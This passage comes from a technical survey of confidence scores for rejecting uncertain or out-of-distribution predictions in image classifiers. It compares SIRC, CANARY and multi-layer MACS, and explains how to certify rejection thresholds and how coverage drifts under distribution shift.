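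| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54% | 30% |
| Energy score | 70% | 35% |
| ViM (energy and residual, added together) | 78% | 38% |

SIRC accepts fewer foreign images and is almost no worse at detecting ordinary mistakes. ViM simply adds the same residual to the energy score, so a misleading residual can distort the result. On frames from colonoscopy videos, where the residual alone was worse than chance, ViM accepted 45% of the foreign images, compared with 14% for the energy score alone. The rate for SIRC with entropy was within one percentage point of the rate for entropy alone.

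The best choice also depends on how the detector will be used. The plain MSP was best when nearly all inputs were familiar, or when ordinary mistakes did much more harm than foreign images. SIRC was better when foreign images were more common or more harmful. An operator can decide how harmful each kind of error is, but rarely knows how many foreign inputs to expect.

The improvement doesn't appear on every network. In the OpenOOD tests, SIRC with the sum of the features lowered the AURC from 0.368 to 0.355 on CIFAR-100 mixed with far images, but raised it from 0.098 to 0.102 on ImageNet with a transformer. *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) found that each feature statistic helps on some foreign datasets and not on others, and extended SIRC to combine several statistics. *GPify* instead combines the softmax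 probability with a normalizing flow, with results comparable to the best existing methods.

### CANARY: how typical an image is of its predicted class

*ShiftGuard* found that adding a distance to the predicted class's mean made the MSP worse at detecting mistakes. Shin and Kim offer a general reason why such distances add little. A distance in the full feature space mostly measures how well separated the classes are, and the MSP already contains that information. In their tests, measuring distances within the predicted class instead of across all classes raised AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MSP.

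CANARY, the detector they built from this finding, works as follows:

1. Take the features of the correctly classified training images and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. What remains is the residual.
2. Measure how far a new image's residual is from its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance into a typicality value, t, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a greater distance. Convert the MSP in the same way into its percentile, c.
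4. Compute the score w × ln(c) + (1 − w) × ln(t), with the weight w that gives the best AUROC on familiar validation images.

If w is 0.9, an image with an MSP at the 60th percentile and a very unusual residual (t = 0.01) gets the same score as an image with an MSP at the 39th percentile and a typical residual (t = 0.5). The residual can lower a prediction's rank, but the MSP remains the main signal.

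The comparison with other scores covers 77 shifted ImageNet test sets, including corrupted photographs, paintings and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Each figure is the average of AURC minus the ideal AURC, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 320.1 | 77.6 | 109.7 |
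| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 60.1 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| CANARY | 57.8 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

CANARY's gains are consistent but small. It raises AUROC by 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 and by 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4. Its main advantage is that it rarely does worse than the MSP. It matched or beat the MSP in 382 of the 385 tests mentioned earlier, while SIRC did so in only 289. CANARY's worst loss was 0.1 on the table's scale, compared with 15.0 for SIRC.

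The gain from CANARY depends on how well the MSP ranks clean images, so an operator can roughly predict it. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. The version with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08.

Conditioning on the predicted class still matters for unusual natural photographs, where a typicality score that ignored it lost most of its benefit and made results worse for ViT-B/16. CANARY can't catch a mistake when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class. All 385 tests used known classes, so they don't show whether CANARY detects new ones.

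### One score from many layers

SIRC and CANARY use features from only the last layer. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) introduces MACS, a score built from up to 25 layers, and tests it on ordinary mistakes, out-of-distribution images and adversarial attacks. At each layer, MACS compresses the activations, assigns them to clusters, and estimates the probability of each class from the training labels in those clusters. Together, these probabilities form a map of how the evidence for each class develops through the network. The score is the similarity between this map and the typical map for the predicted class.

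They set a single threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions on clean CIFAR-100 images, then left it unchanged. These are the shares of other inputs that a ViT-B/16 detector accepted:

| Input | MSP | MACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 57% | 55% |
| House numbers | 34% | 34% |
| Scenes | 49% | 40% |
| Iterative attack (BIM) | 69% | 51% |
| Boundary-seeking attack (DeepFool) | 30% | 23% |

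MACS matched or beat the MSP in every row, although its AUROC for ordinary mistakes was lower (0.87 against 0.90). It still let through about half of the mistakes and half of the iterative attacks. None of the attacks was designed to account for MACS, so these figures are little guide to how it would do against an attacker who knows how it works. The extra computation roughly doubled the running time on this network.

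A detector that learns how to combine scores from one kind of out-of-distribution image can fail on another. When Capelli and colleagues fitted the layer weights of a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector to scenes, it detected new scenes with an AUROC of 0.99. When they fitted the weights to house numbers instead, the AUROC on scenes fell to 0.03, far below chance.

### Setting a threshold

Setting a threshold for a target coverage is easy and needs no labels. To accept 80% of predictions, an operator can score 1,000 validation images and place the threshold so that 800 of them pass. Setting a threshold for a target error rate requires labels and a margin for sampling error.

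In the earlier list of ten predictions, a threshold of 0.95 accepts four, all of them right. Four right answers are weak evidence of a low error rate. Even if the true error rate were 53%, four accepted predictions would all be right about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the operator would need at least 59 accepted predictions with no mistakes.

*ShiftGuard* sets its thresholds with this kind of calculation:

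1. Fix the score and a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each candidate, count the accepted calibration images and the mistakes among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate from these two counts.
4. Among the candidates whose bound is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most images.

With a target error rate of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, the chosen MSP threshold accepted 845 images, 15 of them misclassified. The observed error rate was therefore 1.8%, and the upper bound on the true rate was 4.04%. On the test set, the same threshold accepted 84.8% of the images, and 2.06% of those were misclassified.

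The bound is so far above the observed rate because it has to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. For one threshold fixed in advance, it would have been about 2.7%. Having fewer labels also makes the threshold stricter. The detector accepted 80.4% of the test images with 500 calibration images, but only 70.8% with 250. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same kind of binomial bound to choose an MSP threshold on ImageNet, and excludes thresholds that accept fewer than 25 calibration images.

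Areas under curves don't reflect the difficulty of choosing a threshold in advance, because they summarize performance at every threshold on a labelled test set. They also don't change when every score shifts by the same amount. With a threshold of 0.90, the detector accepts six of the ten predictions. If fog lowered every score by 0.06, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the detector would accept only three.

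### When the data change

A threshold can also miss its target when the scores of correct and wrong predictions behave exactly as before. Suppose a detector always accepts 90% of correct predictions, 30% of mistakes and 40% of foreign inputs. For 1,000 inputs:

| Inputs | Accepted | Wrong or foreign among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 950 correct, 50 wrong | 870 | 1.7% |
| 800 correct, 200 wrong | 780 | 7.7% |
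| 855 correct, 45 wrong, 100 foreign | 823 | 6.5% |

The AUROC for ordinary mistakes could be the same in all three rows, even though the selective risk more than quadruples. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decisions made by language models, therefore defines a threshold's selective risk separately for each distribution that the data pass through.

Experiments confirm that coverage drifts too. In the table of ViT-B/16 results, Capelli and colleagues' figures imply that the MSP detector accepted about 90% of clean CIFAR-100 images. With the same threshold, it accepted 84% of slightly corrupted images and 65% of severely corrupted ones.

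The drift can be much larger and depends on the type of change. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrated thresholds on clean ImageNet images for a method that returns a set of plausible classes, where an empty set amounts to a rejection. On corrupted images, the share of empty sets ranged from 6% under a moderate change in brightness to 76% under a severe change in contrast. An operator who had planned for few rejections could have to review three quarters of the images by hand.

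Rejecting more inputs doesn't necessarily keep the accepted predictions accurate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that as corruption of CIFAR-10 images increased, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the ranking itself has become worse. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found that current methods still reject shifted inputs near the boundary between classes but have difficulty rejecting other shifted inputs. It suggests combining ambiguity rejection with novelty rejection.

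A change in the rejection rate can show that the data have changed, without any new labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a bound on coverage that should hold for familiar data, and treats a violation as a sign of change. In the invented example, the 100 foreign inputs lower coverage from 87% to 82%, while chance would typically move it by about one percentage point. But this method depends on the detector rejecting a larger share of the new inputs. If it also accepted 87% of the foreign inputs, coverage would stay the same, even though about 12% of the accepted inputs would be wrong or foreign.

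*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends comparing the distributions of old and new features and giving more weight to validation examples that resemble the new data. Labelling some of the new inputs and setting the threshold again is more dependable, but it takes time. In *ShiftGuard*'s test, even with an unchanged distribution, the share of images accepted was 14 percentage points lower when the threshold was certified using 250 labelled images than when it was certified using 1,000.
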